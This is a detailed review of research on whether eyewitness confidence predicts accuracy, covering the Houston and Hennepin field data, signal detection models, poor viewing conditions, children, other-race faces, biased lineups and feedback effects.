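An innocent suspect whom the witness had never met before the crime is as unfamiliar as the fillers. If the lineup is fair and the administrator doesn't know who the suspect is, witnesses should choose him no more often than any filler. In a six-person lineup, he would receive about one choice in six. If suspects receive far more than that, the most likely explanation is that many of them are guilty and the witnesses remember them. If confidence is a good sign of accuracy, suspects' share of the choices should rise as witnesses become more confident.

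Earlier studies of police records had found this pattern, but the officers who ran those lineups knew who the suspect was, so they could have steered witnesses towards the suspect and made them more confident. Wixted and Wells knew of only two field studies that recorded confidence and used both blind administrators and lineups designed to be fair.

### Hennepin County

*Improving Eyewitness Identifications* (Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri, 2006) describes a pilot project in which four police departments in Hennepin County, Minnesota, had blind administrators show witnesses photographs one at a time. The departments recorded each witness's confidence in the witness's own words.

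Wixted and Wells counted 175 witnesses who picked someone. Of these, 96 made what the researchers called jump-out identifications, meaning they chose quickly and said they were absolutely certain. In 70 of these cases the witness already knew the suspect. Wixted and Wells set those cases aside because recognising an acquaintance is weak evidence of how well someone remembers a stranger's face. In the other 26 cases, witnesses picked the suspect 25 times and a filler once. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked the suspect about four times. Witnesses who were slower or less certain picked the suspect about 60 percent of the time.

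If the lineups were fair, 25 out of 26 is hard to explain unless nearly all the identified suspects were guilty. Nobody tested the lineups for fairness, although department policy required fillers of similar age, build, skin colour and hairstyle. The jump-out category also combines speed with certainty. Other experiments have found that accurate identifications tend to be faster than mistaken ones, so we cannot tell from the Hennepin result how well confidence alone predicts accuracy.

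### Houston

In a larger study, *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016) analysed 348 six-person photo lineups from the Robbery Division of the Houston Police Department. Investigators who did not know which person was the suspect ran the lineups between January and December 2013. All the suspects were strangers to the witnesses. Witnesses who picked someone rated their confidence as high, medium or low. According to UC San Diego's *Confidence Counts*, the researchers believed this was the first field experiment to include ratings of initial confidence.

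Witnesses chose the suspect in 114 lineups, a filler in 104, and nobody in the remaining 130. Almost half of the choices were therefore known mistakes, but most of the filler choices came from witnesses with low confidence. Highly confident witnesses chose the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times, although there were five times as many fillers as suspects.

Wixted and Wells use the 17 filler choices to estimate how many of the 72 suspects were innocent. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect attracts as many choices as each filler, or a fifth as many as the five fillers together. Seventeen divided by five is 3.4, which they round to three. If three of the 72 suspects were innocent, the other 69, or 96 percent, were guilty.

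This estimate does not depend on how often the police suspected the right person. It assumes that all 17 filler choices came from lineups with an innocent suspect, but some must have come from lineups that included the culprit. Apart from chance variation, 3.4 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Wixted and colleagues reached a similar answer with a simple model of memory, known as a high-threshold model. In this model, a witness who sees a lineup containing the culprit either recognises him, with probability p, or does not. Witnesses who recognise nobody sometimes guess at random, with probability g. The researchers assumed that half of the 348 lineups contained the culprit, which makes n = 174 lineups of each kind. If S is the number of suspects chosen and F the number of fillers, then:

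S = n × [p + (1 − p) × g ÷ 6] + n × g ÷ 6

F = n × (1 − p) × 5g ÷ 6 + n × 5g ÷ 6

Solving the two equations gives:

p = (5S − F) ÷ 5n

g = 6F ÷ (10n − 5S + F)

For high-confidence choices, S is 72 and F is 17, so p is about .39 and g about .07, counting only witnesses who recognised or guessed with high confidence. The expected number of innocent suspects is n × g ÷ 6, or about two, so accuracy is 97 percent. The same calculation gives 87 percent for medium confidence and 64 percent for low confidence.

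The researchers also tried a signal detection model, in which every face seems familiar to some degree, because few people would say that memory either works perfectly or fails completely. The culprit's face usually seems more familiar than the others. The witness picks the most familiar face if its familiarity passes a certain threshold, and says "high confidence" if it passes a higher one. To check the model, Wixted and colleagues applied it to the experiment in which Palmer, Brewer, Weber and Nagesh approached members of the public. They combined the lineups with and without the culprit, as if they came from police files. The model had no information about which lineups included the culprit, but it still accurately estimated how often witnesses had been right at each level of confidence.

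They then applied the model to Houston, assuming in turn that 25, 50 and 75 percent of the lineups contained the culprit. Estimated accuracy stayed high at high confidence every time but changed considerably at low confidence. To estimate the base rate itself, they also had to assume that familiarity varies as much among guilty suspects as among innocent people. This assumption had fitted the experiment's data, and using it they estimated that 35 percent of the Houston suspects were guilty. Wixted and Wells report that the model's estimate of accuracy was about 97 percent for high confidence and closer to 50 percent for low confidence.

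The estimates from both models and the simple division depend on the lineups being fair. The researchers tested this on a random sample of 30 lineups by giving 49 mock witnesses the description of each culprit. The mock witnesses picked the suspect 18 percent of the time on average, close to the one in six expected from a fair lineup. But some of those lineups could still have been unfair, and nobody tested the other 318.

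One reason for caution is that mock witnesses picked out the suspect more often than they should have in another 369 lineups that Houston ran in the same study. In those lineups, the investigator knew who the suspect was but not which photograph the witness was viewing. If witnesses in the 348 blind lineups had chosen an innocent suspect twice as often as the average filler, the estimate of 3.4 innocent suspects would rise to 6.8, and high-confidence accuracy would fall to about 91 percent.

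Some lineups also did not meet the pristine conditions, or the witness had a poor chance to see the robber. Sixty-five witnesses reported that they had seen a photograph of the suspect before the lineup, had been drinking when they saw the crime, or had not been wearing their prescribed glasses. The 72 and 17 choices come from the full set of lineups, including those shown to these witnesses.

The police files offer one check that does not depend on a model of memory. Investigators reported independent evidence of guilt against 97 of the 114 suspects whom witnesses identified (85 percent), and against 67 of the 130 suspects in cases where the witness chose nobody (52 percent). Among the identified suspects, evidence was more common when the witness was more confident, but this trend was not quite statistically significant (p = .055). The investigators decided for themselves what counted as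 evidence, but the results barely changed when a research team reviewed their decisions. These results support the claim that identified suspects were more often guilty, but they are too imprecise to confirm a figure as high as 96 percent.

### Children, rejections and trials

All 15 pooled experiments tested adults. Wixted and Wells cite a review by Brewer and Palmer that lists children, roughly those aged 13 or younger, among the witnesses whose confidence may be a poorer guide to accuracy. A jury therefore cannot rely on the 97 percent figure to judge an identification made confidently by a ten-year-old.

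It also does not apply to witnesses who reject a lineup, because their confidence is less closely related to accuracy. A rejection is still evidence of the suspect's innocence, since witnesses reject lineups more often when the culprit is absent. In the experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, a confident rejection lowered the probability that the suspect was guilty more than a hesitant one did. Choosing a filler is also evidence of innocence, because the witness has found somebody who looks more like the culprit than the suspect does.

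Lineup rejections and filler picks matter most when a crime has several witnesses. In 2008, Clark and Wells analysed many laboratory studies and found that when one witness identified the suspect while two others rejected the lineup or picked fillers, the combined evidence pointed towards innocence in most cases. They did not account for confidence, so their result does not show how far one very confident witness should outweigh two doubtful ones. A jury may never hear about the other two witnesses. In a national survey, 37 percent of American law enforcement agencies said they did not write a report if the witness failed to identify the suspect.

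The results also apply only to confidence stated soon after the choice. Later feedback can change both the confidence a witness expresses at trial and the confidence they remember having had at the lineup, as it seems to have done for Thompson.

Identifications in cases that reach trial may differ in accuracy from identifications at the lineup, even if the jury has a good record of initial confidence. Over 95 percent of criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, and guilty defendants are probably more willing to plead guilty than innocent ones. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 high-confidence identifications, 98 percent of them correct. If all 200 innocent suspects go to trial and 97 percent of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, 294 of the 494 defendants on trial are guilty, or about 60 percent.

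The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If other evidence makes prosecutors twice as likely to pursue a guilty suspect as an innocent one, and a quarter of the guilty choose a trial, then 96 percent of the identified defendants at trial are guilty. Wixted and Wells accept that nobody knows the true numbers, and they advise expert witnesses not to present lineup accuracy as the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

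## Does high confidence still mean high accuracy when memory is weak?

Someone who glimpsed a robber across a car park will remember his face less well than someone who stood beside him for a minute. Psychologists disagree about how far to trust a witness who had a poor view but claims to be certain. In the experiment by Palmer and colleagues, witnesses who were certain were about as accurate after a 5-second view as after a 90-second one. Other researchers have tested longer distances, children and faces of another race, and some found that confident witnesses were wrong much more often.

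The older view, which Deffenbacher put forward in 1980 as the optimality hypothesis, is that confidence and accuracy correlate more closely when the witness had a long, close and calm view of the culprit. *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification*, a paper in Psychological Science, starts from the related idea that good memory raises both accuracy and confidence, so the two should correlate strongly in a group of witnesses whose views varied widely.

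Courts have mostly concluded that a poor view makes any identification suspect. *The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification* (Semmler, Dunn and colleagues, 2018) quotes New Jersey's jury instructions, which list stress, distance, lighting and a visible weapon among the factors jurors should consider. The same instructions describe confidence as "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

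Wixted and Wells argued that under pristine procedures, confident identifications are "remarkably accurate", and they expected this to hold even when the witness had a poor view. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi call this the pristine conditions hypothesis and dispute it in *Estimator variables can matter even for high-confidence lineup identifications* (2021).

### How strongly a face must match

Wixted and colleagues applied a signal detection model to the Houston data. In this model, witnesses claim high confidence when a face matches their memory strongly enough to pass a high threshold. The model also predicts what happens when memory is weak.

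The arithmetic is easiest with a single face. Suppose the match strengths of innocent people follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those of guilty people have the same spread but a higher mean, called d' ("d prime"), which is the model's measure of discriminability. d' shrinks as memory weakens, and at zero the witness is guessing. Suppose also that half of all suspects are guilty.

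| Memory | High-confidence threshold | Guilty above it | Innocent above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (d' = 2) | 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 96% |
| Weak (d' = 1), same threshold | 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 87% |
| Weak (d' = 1), higher threshold | 2.5 | 7% | 0.6% | 91.5% |

If witnesses with weak memories use the same threshold for high confidence as witnesses with strong memories, they confidently accuse as many innocent people but far fewer guilty ones, and the accuracy of confident identifications drops from 96 to 87 percent. They can reduce this loss of accuracy by requiring a better match before they say they are sure.

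Semmler and colleagues propose a rule for how much better the match should be. At any match strength, the height of the guilty curve divided by the height of the innocent curve is the likelihood ratio. With d' at 2 and the threshold at 2, this ratio is about 7.4, so a face that only just reaches the threshold is 7.4 times as likely to come from the guilty group as from the innocent one. To keep the ratio at a chosen value L when d' changes, the witness must put the threshold at:

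ln(L) ÷ d' + d' ÷ 2

The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so when d' falls to 1, the threshold has to rise to 2 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 2 = 2.5. Witnesses who follow this rule are right 91.5 percent of the time when they are confident, but they confidently identify only 7 percent of the guilty.

The rule does not fully restore accuracy to 96 percent, because it fixes the odds only for a face exactly at the threshold. When memory is strong, many guilty faces lie well above the threshold, whereas most faces that pass when memory is weak are barely above it. In this example, accuracy would fall towards 88 percent as d' approached zero, even if witnesses applied the rule perfectly. To stay at 96 percent with d' at 1, they would need a threshold of about 3.3, and they would be sure about only one guilty suspect in a hundred.

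The threshold for making any choice moves the other way. If witnesses pick a face whenever it is more likely to be the culprit's than an innocent person's, this threshold falls from 1 to 0.5 when d' falls from 2 to 1. The thresholds therefore spread apart, so witnesses pick faces that match their memory less strongly but need a stronger match to be sure. Researchers look for this pattern when they test the theory, known as likelihood ratio theory.

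Semmler and colleagues favour the explanation that witnesses have learned from everyday mistakes, without working out any logarithms. For example, someone who has mistakenly waved at a stranger across a street learns that a distant face must match their memory better before they can be confident who it is.

### Ten seconds on a campus or a street

To test the theory, Semmler and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that Lindsay and colleagues published in 2008. Researchers approached about 1,300 people going about their day and asked each of them to look for about ten seconds at one of 11 research assistants, who stood either 4 to 15 metres or 20 to 50 metres away. Some participants saw a six-person lineup on the spot, while others took the test online a day later.

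In the delayed test, d' was 1.73 for short distances and 1.20 for long ones. The lowest threshold hardly moved, but the high-confidence threshold rose from 2.36 to 2.79. When Semmler and colleagues constrained the likelihood ratios to be equal at both distances, the model fitted almost as well. In the published counts, high-confidence accuracy was about 97 percent for short distances and 95 percent for long ones.

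These figures are based on few responses, however, and the long-distance one comes from five correct identifications and two filler choices from target-absent lineups. A version of the model in which nobody moved their thresholds fitted worse, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .052). The delayed test is compatible with likelihood ratio theory but isn't strong evidence for it.

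Among people who took the test immediately, however, high-confidence accuracy fell from 98 percent at short distances to 90 percent at long ones, and the model fit their answers poorly. Semmler and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to hold the face in mind while they answered questions, which real witnesses cannot do for days. That may be right, but they had no separate evidence for it.

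### From 10 feet to 210

In a much larger experiment that has since become available, Ayala, Smith and Wells showed 6,230 online participants a culprit at a simulated distance of 10, 60, 110, 160 or 210 feet, then a fair six-person lineup. They were studying the words witnesses use to justify their choices. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, reanalysed the answers to see how distance affects confident identifications, and compared them with the police lineups from Houston.

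With all distances combined, identifications made with at least 90 percent confidence were about 97 percent accurate, close to the estimate for Houston at the same base rate. A third of the participants confidently identified a suspect at 10 feet (more than 400 identifications), but fewer than 3 percent did at 210 feet (33 identifications). The accuracy of confident identifications stayed very high up to 160 feet and then fell to 89 percent.

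The thresholds also spread farther apart. Participants who had seen the culprit from farther away needed a stronger match to claim high confidence, but a weaker one to choose anybody. This is better evidence that people adjust than the earlier experiment gave, because it covers five distances and thousands of people. The adjustment was incomplete at the longest distance, although the exact size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain because it is based on 33 identifications.

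Wixted and Mickes also used this experiment to check the model behind the Houston estimates. They pooled the target-present and target-absent lineups, as if the answers had come from police files, and used the model to estimate what percentage of the lineups contained the culprit. The estimates were 45 percent when the true figure was 50, and 60 percent when it was 61. When they mixed the lineups so that 35 percent contained the culprit, the estimates were 32 and 37 percent for the two types of lineup. So the model can recover a base rate from pooled data, at least when the lineups are fair.

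Critics suspected that the Houston lineups were unfair because innocent suspects resembled the culprit more than the fillers did. Wixted and Mickes fitted a version of the model that allowed for such a bias. The fit showed no bias, and the base rate stayed at 35 percent. They had first shown that this version detects bias in simulated data, but they used 200,000 simulated lineups, far more than the 348 from Houston. A moderate bias could easily go undetected in a sample that small, so the result is reassuring but not conclusive.

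### Poor views in the Houston files

The Houston records also describe how well each witness saw the robber. Giacona and colleagues classed the view in each case as good if at most one of seven conditions, such as lighting and length of exposure, was unfavourable, and as poor if two or more were. Wixted and Mickes report that highly confident witnesses who picked someone picked the suspect about 87 percent of the time after a good view and 71 percent after a poor one. Giacona and colleagues concluded that poor viewing conditions reduce the accuracy of even confident witnesses.

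Like a calibration curve, their measure counts filler choices as errors, so it understates how often the identified suspects were guilty. After a poor view, 29 of every 100 confident choices were of fillers and the other 71 were of suspects. Dividing the 29 by five, as Wixted and Wells did for Houston as a whole, gives at most about six innocent suspects among the 71, or an accuracy of 92 percent. The same calculation for good views gives 97 percent.

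Wixted and Mickes then turned to the online experiment, where they knew who was guilty. They combined distances to match the Houston figures. Witnesses picked the suspect in 88 percent of confident choices at 10 and 60 feet, and in 73 percent at 110 and 160 feet. Suspect identifications were 98 percent correct at the shorter distances and 96 percent correct at the longer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop that Giacona and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a small fall in the accuracy that matters to a court. This comparison excludes the 210-foot group, which picked fillers in nearly half of its confident choices, a worse record than that of the Houston witnesses with poor views.

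### An experiment near chance

The lowest figure for adults comes from an experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020), which had 3,762 participants and simulated distances of 3, 10 and 20 metres. Wixted and Mickes estimated the results from its tables and graphs. At 3 metres, d' was 1.58 and about 97 percent of confident identifications were correct. At 20 metres, d' was 0.29. Of the 1,194 people tested at that distance, 19 confidently identified a suspect, and 63 percent of these identifications were correct.

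Wixted and Mickes think the more robust finding is that people were rarely confident at 20 metres. They argue that with so few confident identifications, a handful of careless participants could have lowered the accuracy.

That explanation has a weakness, since careless people would presumably have turned up at every distance. Wixted and Mickes estimated the seven errors among the 19 by dividing the number of filler choices by six, so there must have been about 42 such choices. By the same arithmetic, there were only about 22 at 3 metres. These rough numbers suggest that confident mistakes became more common as the view got worse. If participants had raised their thresholds as the theory requires, such mistakes should have become rarer.

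### A theft in virtual reality

Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, wanted conditions closer to a real crime, in which a witness may be looking at something else. They put virtual reality headsets on 1,055 people, most of them visitors to children's museums: 485 children aged 5 to 8, 357 aged 9 to 13, and 213 adults. Participants stood in a virtual park and could look in any direction. Two men approached a woman on a bench, talked to her, grabbed her bags and ran. The men's faces were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then saw two lineups, one for each thief, only one of which included the culprit, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "very unsure" to "very sure".

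Memory was poor in every group. Between 12 and 24 percent of participants picked the culprit when he was there, and d' ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. Headset recordings, checked for a fifth of the sample, showed that the thieves had been in view almost the whole time, so most people had not simply looked away. The longer exposure made no significant difference. The experiment therefore shows what people do when memory is weak throughout, rather than comparing good memory with bad.

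Children who were very sure were right about 56 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent. For the older children the figure was about 70 percent, but it is based on six correct identifications and 15 filler choices from target-absent lineups. In an earlier study by Winsor and colleagues, where memory was better, confident children were right 87 percent of the time at ages 4 to 6, 91 percent at 7 to 9, and 97 percent at 10 to 17.

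Moore and colleagues conclude that the pristine conditions hypothesis failed for both children and adults, but their evidence about adults is thin. Adults said they were very sure in only 15 of 426 lineups. They picked somebody in eight of those lineups, and all eight picks were fillers. These were too few answers for the researchers to plot accuracy. Adults who chose the next level down, "sure", were right about 73 percent of the time.

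The age groups differed most in how often they claimed to be very sure. The youngest children did so in almost a third of their lineups, although they could barely tell the thieves from strangers. Adults also had weak memories but almost never claimed to be very sure. Unlike the youngest children, they seem to have known that their memories were weak, as likelihood ratio theory predicts.

### Faces of another race

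People often recognise faces of their own race better than those of another. In *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026) showed 202 White and 203 Asian participants four 30-second videos, each of a man stealing money from a purse. Two of the thieves were White and two were East Asian. After each video, participants spent half a minute on a puzzle and then saw a lineup one face at a time, twice through, before choosing.

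Asian participants, most of whom lived in the United States, recognised Asian and White thieves about equally well. White participants recognised White thieves better, with a d' of 2.45 against 1.79 for Asian thieves. When White participants were more than 90 percent confident, the interval for their accuracy was 95 to 99 percent for White thieves and 82 to 93 percent for Asian thieves. Their accuracy was also lower for Asian thieves at two of the three other confidence levels. Töredi and colleagues see this as support for the optimality hypothesis.

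The comparison depends on a single Asian face, because Töredi and colleagues dropped the results for the other Asian thief after finding that one of his lineups was biased. Judging by how participants' choices were spread, the target-absent lineups also had more plausible faces for White thieves (about three and a half to four) than for Asian thieves (about one and a half to two and a half). The researchers allowed for this when they estimated false identifications, but an experiment with fairer lineups and more faces could produce a different result. The study's summary measures of calibration did not differ significantly between the races.

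### Where the two sides disagree

For moderately poor views, much of the disagreement is about how to describe the results. Moore and colleagues count high-confidence accuracy below 95 percent as a failure of the hypothesis, a standard they took from Wixted and Wells's remark that it was 95 to 100 percent in most experiments. They therefore count the 89 percent at 210 feet as a failure, while Wixted and Mickes describe it as far above chance. Moore and colleagues list the paper by Semmler and colleagues as evidence both for and against the hypothesis, because distance made little difference to high-confidence accuracy in one test but reduced it to 90 percent in another.

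A juror would have reason to care about a fall from 97 to 89 percent, because it means that errors rise from 3 in 100 to 11 in 100. Those figures apply when half of all suspects are guilty. If only 35 percent are, as in the Houston estimate, the same witnesses would be right about 95 percent of the time after a good view and 81 percent after a poor one.

Confident identifications become rare when the view is poor, so the police have fewer confident mistakes to deal with. This doesn't help the juror, because the witness in court is one of the few who were certain. The juror needs to know how often witnesses who were certain despite a poor view are right.

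Researchers disagree about which evidence counts when memory is very weak. Wixted and Mickes accept that accuracy may break down as d' approaches zero. But they do not think a few dozen identifications by volunteers can show that this happens with real witnesses, who may decline to view a lineup if they hardly saw the culprit's face. Moore and colleagues answer that nobody knows how weak real witnesses' memories usually are, or therefore when it is safe to rely on their confidence.

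The evidence is consistent with adults lowering their confidence a good deal, but not enough, when memory is weak. Across a wide range of viewing conditions, they make far fewer confident identifications as memory weakens, but those they make remain mostly correct. When overall accuracy is close to chance, limited evidence suggests that the accuracy of confident identifications falls steeply. There is even more reason for caution with young children.

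This is hard to turn into advice about a particular crime, because we can't tell from the viewing conditions how strong a witness's memory is. Ayala's participants remembered a culprit well at a simulated 60 feet, while Lockamyeir's performed near chance at 66 feet. Viewing for 34 seconds in the virtual park left a weaker memory than viewing for ten seconds in Lindsay's experiment, even when Lindsay's assistant stood at least 20 metres away.

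## What makes confident identifications unreliable?

Witnesses who saw a culprit only from a distance can usually tell that they remember little, and most of them report less confidence. But witnesses have little reason to doubt a mistaken choice when an innocent suspect seems familiar because of a close resemblance to the culprit, or when an officer congratulates them and the praise feels like proof.

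Influences before the choice can change both whom witnesses pick and how sure they are, while later influences can change only their confidence. Police can keep later comments from altering the record by recording confidence immediately, but this does not correct for a biased lineup.

### Lineups that favour one face

Wixted and Wells used an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues (2015) to measure how much a biased lineup reduces accuracy. Volunteers watched a video of a mock crime and saw a fair or biased six-person lineup immediately or 48 hours later. They picked the innocent suspect disproportionately often from the biased lineups but not from the fair ones. At the top of a seven-point confidence scale, suspect identifications were 100 percent correct from fair lineups and 80 percent correct from biased ones. One point lower, the figures were 96 and 75 percent.

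In the experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange, the culprit had a distinctive feature, such as a black eye, and in the unfair lineups only the suspect had it. High-confidence identifications were about 66 percent accurate in these lineups, compared with about 86 percent in the fair ones. Witnesses who remember the black eye better than the face have a reason to choose the only person with a black eye. But an innocent suspect in these lineups has one too, so it can make witnesses more confident without helping them tell him from the culprit.

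In an experiment published in 2012, Mickes, Flowe and Wixted created an innocent suspect by using Photoshop to slightly alter the culprit's hair colour, skin tone, nose and face shape. Each lineup contained either the culprit or the innocent suspect. When all the faces were shown at once, witnesses picked the culprit 50 percent of the time and the innocent suspect 26 percent of the time. If the two kinds of lineup were equally common, about 66 percent of all suspect identifications would be correct. High-confidence identifications were only slightly more accurate, at about 70 percent.

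In two other experiments with unfair lineups, high-confidence identifications were 88 and 85 percent accurate. The loss of accuracy therefore varies a lot, presumably with how much the innocent suspect stands out. Poor fillers can also raise confidence directly. Charman, Wells and Joy found in 2011 that adding fillers who looked nothing like the culprit made witnesses more confident when they chose an innocent lookalike.

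Wixted and Wells found no DNA exoneration in which an innocent suspect seemed to resemble the culprit purely by chance. They worry more about resemblance that the investigation produces, as in Michael McAlister's case.

### What witnesses hear and see before the lineup

In Quinlivan's experiment, telling witnesses in advance that the culprit would be in the lineup made them more confident in their mistakes. *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* (Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, 2017), a commentary on Wixted and Wells's review, cites a different finding from an older review by Steblay (1997). Biased instructions made witnesses more confident when the culprit was present but had little effect when he was absent, which would make confidence a better guide to accuracy. The findings may differ because Steblay reviewed instructions given at the lineup, while Quinlivan's witnesses heard the suggestion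 earlier.

An officer who knows who the suspect is can also steer the witness towards him, though this does not always make the witness more confident. In a 2013 test by Clark and colleagues, witnesses steered to the culprit were as confident as usual, but those steered to an innocent suspect were less confident. Their doubts would have been a useful warning to a jury.

Other influences are beyond the control of the police. In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) imagine that a customer punches a shop clerk. In hospital, the clerk reads about a man arrested for punching a tourist, sees the man's mugshot and decides that he is the attacker. The police then put the man in a lineup, and the clerk picks him with high confidence. Even if the lineup is fair and the administrator is blind, the clerk has already identified the man from a mugshot, without any fillers.

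Berkowitz and colleagues examined 703 exonerations in which mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to the conviction. In 321 (46 percent), an eyewitness had led the police to the suspect, for example by describing the culprit or by spotting someone in the street. The count doesn't measure how often this affected confidence at the lineup. But if a witness has already pointed out a man in the street, a lineup that includes him is at least the second test of the witness's memory.

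Witnesses can also influence each other. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh, 29 witnesses waited together and discussed what they had seen before police interviewed them. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* that only 58 percent of the details they gave matched the security footage. In a Norwegian study of armed robberies, 87 percent of the checkable details in witnesses' descriptions were correct. The two groups saw different crimes, so the discussion may not explain the whole difference, but the researchers who studied the Lindh case thought it was the most likely cause.

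### Praise after the choice

In 1998 Wells and Bradfield tested how feedback affects witnesses who have already made a choice. They showed volunteers a lineup without the culprit, so everyone who picked a face was wrong. They told some of these witnesses, "Good, you identified the suspect," and told others nothing. Then they asked the witnesses how confident they had been when they made their choice.

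Witnesses were asked how confident they had been before the feedback, but those who had heard praise remembered being more confident than those who had not. They also said they had had a better view of the culprit and paid more attention. Most denied that the feedback had influenced their answers about confidence, but it had influenced them as much as those who admitted it. Asking witnesses whether a remark affected them is therefore not a useful safeguard.

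Later experiments confirmed the effect. Steblay, Wells and Douglass combined results from 7,000 participants in *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014). Wixted and Wells report that in this meta-analysis, confirming feedback raised confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a bell curve, feedback of this kind would make a mistaken witness of average confidence more confident than about 84 percent of mistaken witnesses who received none.

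Praise weakens the relationship between confidence and accuracy because it raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of correct ones. Suppose that correct witnesses are 75 percent confident on average and mistaken ones 50 percent. If praise adds 5 points for the correct witnesses and 20 for the mistaken ones, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 10, and confidence becomes less useful for telling the two groups apart.

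The changes in reported view and attention matter because courts use these reports to judge whether an identification is credible. A juror may treat a witness's reports of certainty, a clear view and close attention as three separate reasons to believe the witness, even though one remark by a detective could have strengthened all three. An earlier meta-analysis, *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006), found smaller effects on estimates of more objective facts, such as how long the culprit was in view. Feedback that the witness was wrong also had a smaller effect than praise.

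Lineup administrators can give witnesses feedback without commenting on their choice. In video recordings from Garrioch and Brimacombe's experiment, the administrators' tone or body language after the choice varied with whom they believed to be the culprit. Telling officers not to comment would not have prevented this, which is another reason to use administrators who don't know who the suspect is.

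Witnesses can also become more confident without any reaction from the administrator, such as when they hear that another witness picked the same person or when they see the suspect again. In a 1981 experiment, Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay found that confidence rose when witnesses prepared for cross-examination. Wixted and Wells think going over the event makes a memory more vivid and easier to retrieve, and so makes it seem truer, even if it is false.

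### An experiment with good and bad feedback

An experiment in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* (Bell, Menne and Buchner, 2026) shows how feedback affects a CAC plot. The 1,565 participants watched a video of four football fans attacking a rival supporter at a bus station. Each then saw four six-person lineups, one for each attacker, and two of the lineups contained the culprit.

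After each choice, the screen displayed one of two messages, regardless of whether the participant was right. The positive message was "You did very well! This matches what most people answered." The negative one told participants that most people had given a different answer. They then rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Bell and colleagues published the counts, from which suspect-identification accuracy can be calculated:

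| Confidence | Correct after negative feedback | Correct after positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–30%) | 142 of 207 (69%) | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| Moderate (31–70%) | 234 of 331 (71%) | 195 of 282 (69%) |
| High (71–100%) | 242 of 277 (87%) | 375 of 484 (77%) |
| All | 618 of 815 (76%) | 623 of 843 (74%) |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same after positive and negative feedback, as expected if the feedback came after the choice. But confident identifications were ten percentage points less accurate after positive feedback. Positive feedback produced about one and a half times as many confident identifications of culprits as negative feedback did, and about three times as many of innocent suspects (109 versus 35).

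The study had no group without feedback, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from praise and how much from discouragement. Each participant also saw both messages, and an earlier one may have changed the effect of a later one. The lineups were slightly biased against innocent suspects, who received about a quarter of the choices when the culprit was absent, instead of the sixth expected in a fair lineup. This may help explain why even the 87 percent is below the levels in most experiments with fair lineups.

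Bell and colleagues also used a model to estimate why participants chose as they did. In the model, people either detect the culprit, pick a suspect whose photograph stands out, or guess. The last two account for all identifications of innocent suspects. Detection accounts for an estimated three-quarters or so of correct identifications.

Feedback changed confidence in guesses far more than confidence in detections. When participants had detected the culprit or his absence, they were 72 percent as likely to be highly confident after negative feedback as after positive feedback. When they had guessed at a face, they were only 24 percent as likely. Bell and colleagues suggest that people rely more on outside cues when they have no memory to go by.

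### Suggestion as a change in match strength

The signal detection model can show how much a given amount of suggestion would matter. In the earlier example with d' = 2, witnesses identify a suspect whose match strength is above 1 and are highly confident if it is above 2. Suppose some influence raises the perceived match strength by 1 unit, either for every suspect or only for innocent ones.

| Influence | Guilty, high confidence | Innocent, high confidence | High-confidence accuracy | All identifications, if it acts before the choice | All identifications, if it acts after |
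|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.3% | 96% | 84% | 84% |
| Adds 1 to every match | 84% | 16% | 84% | 66% | 84% |
| Adds 1 to innocent matches only | 50% | 16% | 76% | 63% | 84% |

Adding 1 to every match leaves d' at 2, because the guilty and innocent averages stay the same distance apart, but high-confidence accuracy falls from 96 to 84 percent. Witnesses are now highly confident about half of all suspects, up from about a quarter, and the extra identifications are based on weaker matches. Witnesses could restore the 96 percent by raising their threshold for high confidence from 2 to 3, but only if they noticed the influence, and most witnesses in the feedback experiments did not.

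If the influence acts only on innocent faces, as could happen when an innocent suspect resembles the culprit, d' falls to 1 and high-confidence accuracy to 76 percent. Raising the threshold to 3 only partly helps, because accuracy rises to about 87 percent but witnesses confidently identify only 16 percent of the guilty.

Real feedback probably falls between these two cases, since it affects mistaken witnesses more than correct ones. If it added 1 to match strength for innocent suspects and 0.5 for guilty ones, high-confidence accuracy would be about 81 percent. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions, because the meta-analysis measured changes in confidence ratings, not match strength.

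The last two columns show that an influence of the same size reduces high-confidence accuracy equally whether it acts before or after the choice. But an influence before the choice leads some witnesses to identify innocent people they would otherwise have passed over. If the influence comes afterward, the choices stay the same, and the identifications recorded with high confidence when they were made are still 96 percent accurate.

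### Testing a witness twice

Wixted and colleagues argue that showing a suspect to a witness in a memory test strengthens the witness's memory of that face, so the face produces a stronger match on a later test, whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. In their view, only the first test can provide untainted evidence.

In the model, showing the witness a suspect again resembles adding to every suspect's match before the witness makes a second choice. If the second lineup has new fillers, the suspect is also the only familiar face, as Ronald Cotton was when Jennifer Thompson saw him in the live lineup. A witness may recognise the suspect from the photographs and believe they recognise him from the crime. This can happen even if nobody says anything and the administrator doesn't know who the suspect is.

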